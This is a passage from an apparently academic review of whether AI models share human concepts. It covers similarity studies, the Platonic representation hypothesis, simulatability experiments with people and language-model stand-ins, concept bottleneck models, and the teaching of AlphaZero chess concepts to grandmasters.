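In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for words. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. Most people think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. They tested more than 40 language models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The study needed access to the models' internal representations, so it left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

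The researchers grouped the words by the distances between their representations and compared these groups with the human categories. Scores at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size.

The match was much weaker within categories. They measured how close each item's word was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models designed to generate text.

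Together with the image results, this suggests that models match people best on which named category something belongs to, and less well on finer comparisons within a category or broader ones between categories. The typicality scores come from representations of isolated words, so they may understate how much the models encode about typicality. A model might still answer correctly if asked whether robins or penguins are more typical birds.

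Shani and colleagues then asked whether models and people make the same trade-off between compression and detail. Sorting things into a few large groups is simple but loses detail. They score any grouping by adding two costs:

L = complexity + β × spread.

*Complexity* is the amount of information, in bits, that a group's name gives about which item someone means. For eight items, it is 0 bits if they form one group, 1 bit if they form two groups of four, and 2 bits if they form four groups of two. *Spread* is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The constant β is the weight given to spread, which the researchers set to 1. A lower L means a more efficient grouping.

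The groups derived from the models had a lower L than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because these support flexible reasoning.

The result is weaker than it sounds. Spread depends on distances in a model's representation, and k-means, the grouping method, works by making this spread small. If the human categories are scored using the same distances, as the formula suggests, they are at a disadvantage because people didn't form them to minimize that spread. The conclusion about flexible reasoning is an interpretation that the experiment didn't test, and the study found no reliable relationship between a model's L and its score on a general knowledge test.

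### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reasoned that pictures and sentences are produced by the same world, like the shadows in Plato's cave, so a model that learns enough from either will end up with the same structure. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brain activity and examines whether the factors that should make models' representations more similar to each other also make them more similar to brain activity.

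The evidence came from captioned pictures, with a vision model processing the pictures and a language model processing the captions. For each picture-caption pair, researchers find the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, then count how many pairs appear on both lists. If three do, the pair scores 0.3. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would average about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that better language models had higher scores, and they reported similar trends for measures that compare all the distances at once.

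Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test on 204 pairs of models and found two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are:

- **Width.** Larger models usually have more units per layer. On some measures, even random and unrelated activations look similar if there are many units and few items, and in this test the widest layers had eight units for every item.
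- **Depth.** Researchers usually don't know which layers ought to match, so they compare every pair and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 40 layers give 1,600.

They corrected for both by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They set a cut-off that about 95% of the shuffled runs didn't exceed, and counted only the part of a score above it. For example, if the real score is 0.40 and the cut-off is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

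After the correction, the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly placed the same items close together, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

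*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on them. The researchers therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the items, then counts how many links two models share. This measure also generally rose with ability after the correction. The trend weakened when the researchers required the lengths of the links to match too, and the neighbour trend weakened under the same requirement. So models seem to agree increasingly about which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less about exact distances.

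Even the fall in the overall measures is now disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider global convergence an open question.

The finding about neighbours has survived every test so far. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers have no consensus about what the models are converging on. One possible reason for convergence is that the world contains natural latents, which any good predictor would have to represent in some form. Another is that people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so models might converge on what people notice and mention. That would help people understand the models but wouldn't show that the models had found the structure of reality.

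### Whether scaling will close the gap

Most tests of the Platonic hypothesis compare models with other models, so they don't show whether models are also becoming more like people. Hewitt and colleagues use the term *automatic convergence* for the view that they are. The argument for this view is that models have gone from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry and code, so further scaling should close the remaining gap with people. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives the view some support, because it found that language models' representations of concepts converge on a structure that predicts human judgments.

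Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons for doubting it. First, models respond to things that people can't make sense of. Changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and they expect such cases to persist. Second, future systems will outperform people by doing things that people don't yet know how to do.

The second argument needs more support, because better performance is a reason to suspect that machines have concepts people lack, but doesn't prove it. A calculator is faster and more accurate than anyone at long division, yet it uses no concept that people lack. A Go program might likewise win partly because it considers more positions, although its play may also depend on patterns that no player has noticed.

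The evidence doesn't support automatic convergence very well either. BERT-large's result shows that size alone doesn't determine how closely a model matches human categories, and Muttenthaler and colleagues closed much of the gap by training on human judgments rather than by making models larger. Both sides could be partly right. If models come to share nearly all human concepts and develop many of their own, the overlap will grow, and so will the set of model concepts that humans lack.

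Nearly all the human data concern everyday objects and words, which people already understand well. A better test would use a subject in which machines outperform people. Professional Go players could judge which of three positions is the odd one out, and researchers could compare their choices with those of programs of increasing strength. If convergence is automatic, agreement should keep rising as the programs get stronger. Hewitt and colleagues' view suggests that agreement would rise until the programs reached professional strength and then fall.

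### Identical tables with different meanings

Two agents can have the same similarity table and still disagree about every case. Suppose an engineer reverses one unit in the retrained classifier, so that it is 4 for a husky and 0 for a wolf, but leaves the rest of the program alone. Every distance stays the same, so the correlation with the person is still 0.93. But the classifier now labels wolves as huskies and huskies as wolves. The similarity table doesn't show this change because it records only how similar the photographs are to each other, not their labels.

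Philosophers call a related worry the disjunction problem. If a unit is active for every wolf and for an occasional husky, it might represent "wolf" and sometimes activate in error, or represent "wolf or wolf-like husky" and always activate correctly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger account of what determines a representation's content, and suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks. This is easy for the reversed classifier, because asking it to label one photograph would reveal the problem.

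High average agreement can also hide disagreement about the concept that matters most. Suppose a person and a model judge the similarity of every pair among 1,000 photographs of mushrooms, ten of which show the deadly death cap. Only 9,945 of the 499,500 pairs, about 2%, include a death cap. The model could group all ten with the edible mushrooms and still match the person almost perfectly overall, even though it would be unsafe to use for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

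Breaking the score down by kind of comparison can reveal differences that an average would conceal. In tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier matched people on more than 80% of class-boundary triplets but only 36% of coarse ones. However, researchers can break a score down only by distinctions they have already thought of.

### Concept frustration

*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect that a concept is missing, without knowing in advance what it is, by looking for known concepts whose relationships don't fit together.

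They illustrate this with someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But a traveller who goes down into the ocean gets closer to both, and can't make sense of this without a concept of depth.

Parisini and colleagues turn the example into a test involving two known concepts and a third direction found in the model's activations. Each pair gets a plus if the two tend to rise together, or a minus if one tends to fall as the other rises. In the example, depth has a minus with each polar distance. Since both distances fall as depth increases, they might be expected to rise and fall together, so the two minuses imply a plus between them. Their actual sign on the surface is a minus. When the implied and actual signs differ,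 the three are called *frustrated*, a term from the physics of magnets.

Frustration is better thought of as a clue that the known concepts leave something out than as a logical contradiction. Three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another, as long as the correlations aren't too strong.

The test measures distances between activations, giving more weight to directions that would change the model's answer, especially when the model is unsure. It does this because a model may represent many things that have no bearing on its answer. In 50 simulations of a round world and 50 of a flat one, frustration was significantly higher in the round world when measured with these weighted distances, while ordinary distances didn't distinguish the two.

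The researchers also ran tests on real data with *concept bottleneck models*, which score a list of concepts chosen by people and then base their answer only on those scores. One task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the hidden concept was the intensity of the sentiment, which rises with both. The other task was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, with the pattern on the wings as the hidden concept. In both tasks, the two known concepts were more frustrated when the hidden concept was missing from the list than when the researchers added it.

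This evidence is preliminary. Both results were barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and came from ten splits of the same data that overlap, so they aren't fully independent. The test also uses the most frustrating direction among a sparse autoencoder's features, which can vary with the random seed.

More importantly, the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it. People already have concepts for sentiment intensity and wing patterns, so the experiments show that the test can detect a concept missing from a list, but not whether it can detect one that people lack. If it flagged a direction that matched no human concept, people would still have to work out what it meant and might need a new word for it.

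## Whether explanations let people predict a model

The similarity scores in the previous section measure how closely a model's sorting of things matches a person's, but not whether the person knows where the two differ. One way to test this is to have the person read an explanation and then predict the model's output, a measure called simulatability. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed this test of interpretability in 2017, and experiments since then have often found that explanations help people less than people think.

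### Two ways to test prediction

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two designs. In *forward simulation*, someone predicts the model's output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the model's output for an altered version of that input.

In a forward test with the husky classifier, a researcher might show a student ten labelled photographs with explanations and ask the student to predict the label of an eleventh. In a counterfactual test, the researcher might show a husky on snow that the classifier labelled "wolf", with an explanation that highlights the snow, and ask what the label would be if grass replaced the snow. The counterfactual test checks the explanation more directly because the researcher can change the feature the explanation mentions.

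Suppose the student predicts 80% of the labels correctly. That doesn't show that the explanations helped, because the student might have got 80% without them. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out four precautions:

- **A baseline.** People also make predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- **Separate test cases.** The explanations never describe the cases that people have to predict. LIME's output, for instance, includes the model's probability for its answer, so anyone who saw it for a test case could read off the prediction.
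- **Balance.** The model is right on half of the test cases and wrong on the other half. Someone who just names the animal in each photograph, and knows nothing about the classifier, then scores 50%.
- **Forced answers.** People must predict every case. Otherwise an explanation that applied to only a few easy cases could look very good.

### The first controlled experiments

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two models, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and another that judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 predictions.

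Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20). In the counterfactual tests, explanations that showed the most similar known case raised accuracy by 10 points (1 to 18). No other improvement was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons by grouping the same answers first by subject (reviews or incomes) and then by type of test. Chance alone would make about one in 20 look significant.

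The students always made predictions about the same cases first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticized this order and assigned different people to each condition. They also gave no explanations for the test cases, so participants had to learn a rule from the earlier cases. To make the test depend less on memory, they let participants consult reference material while they answered.

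Their experiment had a comparison group and asked people to predict new labels, unlike Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with the huskies. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's labels and then predicted its labels for seven new ones.

One group saw no explanations, and six groups saw maps from different attribution methods. An eighth group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the model, to check whether any extra picture would make people pay more attention. The three tasks used images of huskies and wolves, leaves from two plant families, and two fox species that a standard image classifier often confused. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests.

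| Task | No explanation | Map unrelated to the model | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% |

Three methods were significantly better than no explanation for the huskies and wolves, and three were for the leaves, but only one method helped with both. None helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues conclude from the unrelated maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, since those maps made only a small difference and people did slightly better with them than without them on the leaves.

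Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed for the foxes because they show which parts of an image a model uses, but not what it detects there. A map can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether the model responds to pointed ears or rounded ones. Consistent with this, the maps were less useful when the areas they highlighted looked alike in both classes. But the study included only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could be responsible. They also found that a standard automatic score for faithfulness didn't predict which maps would help people.

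### Language models' explanations of themselves

A language model can explain its answer in words, which could tell people what it was looking for as well as where it looked. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether these explanations help people predict the model, even though they may be unfaithful.

The study used yes/no questions that require some unstated knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Twenty-eight volunteers, all students or doctoral researchers, saw GPT-4's answer to one question and then predicted its answer to a related one. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and later with it. They had to choose "yes" or "no" every time and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

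Hong and Roth altered the questions in seven ways, including changing a quantity (turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?") and reversing an assumption behind the question. Three language models also wrote follow-up questions. Each phase had 100 predictions for each kind of question.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
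| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Changed a quantity | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Two separate groups making 700 predictions each would differ by at least this much about four times in ten by chance. The same people answered in both phases, so the comparison may be more sensitive than that, but Hong and Roth acknowledge their study had limited power to detect small effects. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38.

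The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Volunteers always made predictions with explanations after making them without, so practice may have contributed. An explanation full of relevant facts can also help people work out the true answer to the next question, which is a good guide to the model's answer if the model is usually right. Hong and Roth told the volunteers to predict the model's answer rather than give their own, but the volunteers could still use facts they had learned from the explanations.

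The volunteers' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer inferred from this that few students are *guaranteed* lunch. Explanations could also mislead. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer expected the model to call police work dangerous and dropped a correct prediction.

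### When a language model stands in for a person

Testing people takes time and money, so many researchers use another language model to make the predictions instead. Cost isn't always a good reason to do this, since Colin and colleagues estimated that they could test one explanation method on one task with human participants for about $50.

Hong and Roth used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 as stand-ins for people. On average, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15, compared with two points for people. Step-by-step reasoning helped no more than short justifications written after the answer.

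Much of this difference comes from the scoring. Unlike the volunteers, the stand-ins could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 57% of the time without explanations and 91% of the time with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. Replacing each declined answer with a coin flip would halve the overall gain, with scores of about 69% without explanations and 85% with them.

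That is still far more than people gained, so the stand-ins may be better at using explanations. But their predictions were a poor guide to people's. On the questions both answered, they matched only 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them.

A more basic problem is that a stand-in can score well without using the explanations at all, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by occupation. The stand-ins were four language models with up to 15 billion parameters. Some received examples of the classifier's labels, with or without explanations, while others received only a description of the task and the class names.

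The classifier was right on half of the test cases, so a stand-in that always gave the true label would score 50%. But stand-ins that knew only the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. Even a stand-in that predicted all of the classifier's correct answers would need to predict 40% of its mistakes to reach 70%. Presumably some texts mislead both models in the same way or are mislabeled. Balancing right and wrong cases therefore doesn't fully remove the advantage a stand-in gets from being able to classify the texts itself.

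Explanations usually improved the scores slightly, but one of the four stand-ins did worse with them. The quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference. For a group of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept related to dentists with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another used "D.D.S." and "teeth". The stand-ins averaged 71% with either method. Telling them to predict the classifier, rather than just to classify the text, generally lowered their scores.

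Poché and colleagues suspect that the stand-ins mostly solve the task themselves. Consistent with this, explanations helped most when the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance. But the researchers don't claim to have shown that the stand-ins ignore explanations, because the explanations could have contained little new information.

An earlier project replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to prevent this shortcut, so that a stand-in would have to learn what each label meant. Poché and colleagues show that explanations can then score well just by including the names. They tested a fake explanation that linked each label to its real name, such as "surgeon". It scored higher than all the genuine concept explanations, although it contained no information about how the classifier recognizes surgeons. They recommend including this kind of fake explanation as a check,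 using more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and choosing tasks that stand-ins can't easily solve alone.

They didn't test people, larger models or models that reason before answering, so the problem may be larger or smaller in current systems. A person who knows the subject could take the same shortcut, which is one reason Colin and colleagues chose leaves that non-experts would struggle to classify.

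This problem makes it harder to interpret the conflicting results from recent studies of self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from leading models helped predict their behaviour in seven domains, compared with having no explanations. It also found evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models as stand-ins and found no benefit from the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models. When researchers trained those two models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped weak stand-ins but made strong ones worse at predicting, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

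The study with the negative result looked at mistakes and unusual behaviour. That might explain some of the disagreement, since a model could explain its normal behaviour well but its oddities badly. If so, its explanations would be least reliable for the behaviour that people most need explained.

### Working with models that use named concepts

Concept bottleneck models seem well suited to shared understanding because their answers depend only on their scores for human concepts. People can change a score and see how the answer changes. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how people work with these models.

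In the first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions with a model's help. The model was right about seven of the ten. Everyone saw the model's scores for clinical concepts such as "plaque" and could adjust them with sliders. Half also saw maps of where the model had found each concept. No group worked without explanations, so the study can't show whether the concepts themselves helped.

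In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Half the participants had a model that chose the right move 99% of the time, and half had one that did so 81% of the time. Within each half, there were four groups of about 13 people:

- One group saw only the suggested moves.
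- One also saw the concept scores.
- One could also adjust the scores.
- One could adjust the scores and also saw maps.

Seeing the concepts made people agree with the model more often. Agreement rose from 80% to 85% with the accurate model and from 70% to 74% with the less accurate one. The share of correct moves people chose also rose, from 85% to 91% and from 78% to 81% respectively. Furby and colleagues report p-values of 0.036 for agreement and 0.042 for accuracy, but these come from one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed tests would give about 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance.

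Even if the effects are real, they don't show that people could predict the model. Someone may follow a suggestion because the concepts make it look well founded, or because seeing the card total helps them choose the right move themselves. With the accurate model, following its advice more often is also nearly the same as playing better. For this reason, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) treats predicting a model, following its advice and noticing its mistakes as three separate outcomes. Explanations can make people follow a model's advice more often but notice its mistakes less often. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with over 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI system's decisions, even when the decisions were wrong.

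Being able to adjust concepts didn't significantly improve accuracy in either study. Only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had the sliders used them, and those 23 may have differed from the others in skill or curiosity, so comparing users with non-users doesn't isolate the effect of using the sliders.

A similar problem affects a finding about the doctors. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time when they had adjusted a concept and 82% when they hadn't. Because the model was right 70% of the time, Furby and colleagues suggest that adjusting concepts helped doctors trust it the right amount. But doctors may have adjusted concepts because they already doubted the diagnosis.

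The clearest finding is that people and the models used the same concepts differently. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 adjustments changed the model's diagnosis, and only 29 of the blackjack players' 243 changed the suggested move. The corrections often made the concept scores more accurate but mostly didn't improve the models' answers. A doctor and a model can therefore agree that a photograph shows a plaque but give it different weight in the diagnosis.

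Counterfactual simulation would be easy to add to a study like this. After some practice with the sliders, participants could predict what the model would suggest if the dealer's first card were a six instead of a ten, and then check. That would show whether they had learned how the model combines its concepts.

### Feeling that one understands

In Hong and Roth's study, confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by two percentage points. Some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the questions again, but other studies have found a similar gap. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer, and found no evidence that students predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change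 in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated but didn't clearly improve prediction.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) connects this to what psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People feel that they know how a zip or a bicycle works, but become much less confident when asked to explain it in detail. The paper also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading explanations of it, but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly.

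A study that measures only how well people feel they understand a model can't detect an illusion of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at visual explanations of AI systems, with and without added explanations written by a language model. The written explanations made them feel they understood more and increased their trust. The gains in understanding may be real, but a fluent but wrong explanation could have produced the same ratings. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an unfaithful explanation can be readable and persuasive, and give people unjustified confidence in a model.

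Ratings still have some use, because an explanation that people find too confusing to read is unlikely to help them predict what a model will do. But a developer who chose between explanations only by their ratings could easily pick a misleading one that people like.

### Predicting a model without grasping its reasons

Some people object that predicting a model isn't the same as understanding it. Anyone with a printout of the table in Michie's chess program could predict every move it makes without understanding why any of them was good. Hiding the printout during the test would prevent this, because nobody could memorize the table. But people can also predict a model well by learning a rule that happens to match its behaviour on the cases they see.

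Altered cases can expose many of these rules. Suppose three people have studied the husky classifier. One thinks it labels a picture "wolf" when there is snow, another when the bottom of the picture is light, and the third when the picture is bright overall. All three correctly predict that it will label a photograph of a husky on snow "wolf". A researcher then alters the photograph in two ways.

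| Photograph | Prediction from "snow" | Prediction from "light at the bottom" | Prediction from "bright overall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| Pale sand replaces the snow | husky | wolf | wolf |
| Snow stays, but everything above it is dark | wolf | wolf | husky |

Each rule predicts a different pair of labels for the two alterations, so the classifier's labels will contradict at least two of the three people. Changing the colour of the dog's collar would not have distinguished any of the rules. The test therefore works only if the alterations distinguish the rival rules, and researchers have to think of those rules before they can choose such alterations.

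The explanation also has to be relevant to what was changed in the input. Hase and Bansal's students saw that a model had judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. According to one explanation method, the word "bittersweet" was enough to produce that judgment. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words, and the model judged it negative. The explanation may have been true of the original, but the students couldn't tell from it how the model would judge a review without that word. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

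Altering inputs can't settle every disagreement about a model's reasons. Alice's and Bob's formulas for the XOR network would both predict its output correctly for any input, so only asking what happens when the neurons are set by hand would distinguish them. An engineer who plans to change the network would need that further test, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to know when to rely on the model.

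A person can understand a model's reasons and still fail to predict what it will do. Some students in Hase and Bansal's study had trouble remembering what they had learned when they had to use it. A person might also know all 200 factors that a lender's model uses, and roughly how each one matters, but be unable to add them up in their head. Letting people keep notes or use a calculator would help separate these difficulties from a failure to understand.

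## Teaching people concepts that only the machine has

The explanations in the previous section mostly used concepts that people already had, such as snow, plaques and the total of a hand of cards. A concept that only the machine has is harder to explain, because someone has to teach it first. Schut and colleagues tried to teach such concepts to four of the world's strongest chess players. Other researchers have taught people rules that a program wrote, or coined new words for things that models do.

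### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network rates the possible moves in a position and estimates who is winning. A search then uses the network to explore a tree of continuations, and AlphaZero plays the first move of the best line it finds. Schut and colleagues (preprint 2023; *PNAS* 2025) looked for concepts that could explain why the search chose one line over another.

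They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. For a given position, they take the line AlphaZero chose and a line it considered but rated as worse. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the worse one. They then find the vector v that makes

‖v‖₁ as small as possible, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

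Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The researchers keep this sum small because this tends to set most entries to zero, which meets their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. In practice, the left side must exceed the right by a positive margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition.

Suppose a layer had only three units (the one they used most has 16,384), and the chosen line's activations differed from the worse line's as follows.

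| Moves into the line | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | +1 | +3 | −1 |

Only unit 1 is higher in the chosen line throughout. With a margin of 1, the smallest vector that meets all three conditions has a weight of 1 on unit 1 and 0 on the other two.

A single pair of lines would leave many candidate concepts in a real layer, so the researchers add conditions from other rejected lines, including ones that branch off later. They also reverse the inequality to find concepts that a plan *avoids*, such as losing a piece.

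The method was first checked on concepts that people had already labelled. On positions held back for testing, the vectors satisfied 92% of the conditions for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish. Pushing the network's activations along a theme's vector could also help it solve puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses these directions.

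### Two filters

This search produces many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero learned late by using only positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. They then applied two filters.

The first filter tests whether another AI system can learn the concept. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrate the concept. The researchers train it to imitate the finished program on some of these positions and test it on the rest. For comparison, they train another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on the concept improved much more on its test positions than students trained on random positions. Requiring the student's initial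 agreement to be below one fifth removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its vector more accurately than those from the human games, no matter how many directions were used. This removed 27% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters.

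The novelty filter tests what people know only indirectly. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the filter picks out patterns that are more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. A concept could pass the filter even if players know it well but rarely get a chance to use it, or avoid it as too risky against human opponents.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers turned each surviving concept they used into puzzles, by finding positions where AlphaZero's chosen line showed more of the concept than the lines it rejected. The solution to a puzzle was AlphaZero's move. The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, and the study reports their scores anonymously. Each worked through three phases:

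1. They solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without help.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and some of the continuations it had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts, again without help.

They received no name or description for any concept, so they had to work out the common idea from the examples. The percentages in the table come from the study, and the counts are calculated from those percentages and the number of puzzles.

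| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the answers were independent and studying AlphaZero's lines had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. But nearly half of the improvement comes from the first grandmaster. For the other three, a difference as large as theirs would arise by chance about one time in four.

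The study had no control group of players. The third phase used different puzzles from the first, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied between puzzles. If the later puzzles were easier, scores would have risen without any learning. Giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order would have controlled for this.

A control group could also have shown what the grandmasters learned. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might notice that it often prefers a quiet move to an obvious attack, and start looking for quiet moves. That would raise the player's score on almost any set of AlphaZero's positions, even if the player hadn't grasped the particular concept being taught. The researchers guarded against this with the AI student by training a copy on random positions, but they ran no similar control with the grandmasters.

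The scoring adds further uncertainty because it records only whether the player chose AlphaZero's move. In the third phase, the grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments but played another, which counted as wrong. A player could also choose the right move for a different reason. The scores might therefore understate or overstate how much understanding the players and the program came to share.

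### A concept that one player learned and a concept that another did not

One concept involves improving your own pieces while restricting your opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third.

In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to the square e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king less safe. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if Black's pawn hasn't moved. After seeing these lines, the grandmaster called the provocation "clever" and explained in detail how White could exploit the pawn.

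In one of the new puzzles, the same grandmaster found a bishop move that forces a black rook to keep defending a pawn before White starts play on the other side of the board. In another, they found a bishop move that stops White from advancing a pawn. These moves look different from the earlier ones but serve the same purpose. That is better evidence of learning than recognising a familiar pattern would be, though it comes from only two puzzles.

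The other concept involves playing for space and active pieces when behind in material. In the first phase, a grandmaster chose the same pawn advance as AlphaZero but missed the queen move that was part of its plan, and said afterwards that the idea "didn't occur to me." His answer still counted as correct under the study's scoring. In the third phase, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could keep an extra pawn by replying with a rook move. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook is misplaced after that reply, and White keeps pushing the pawn to weaken Black's position.

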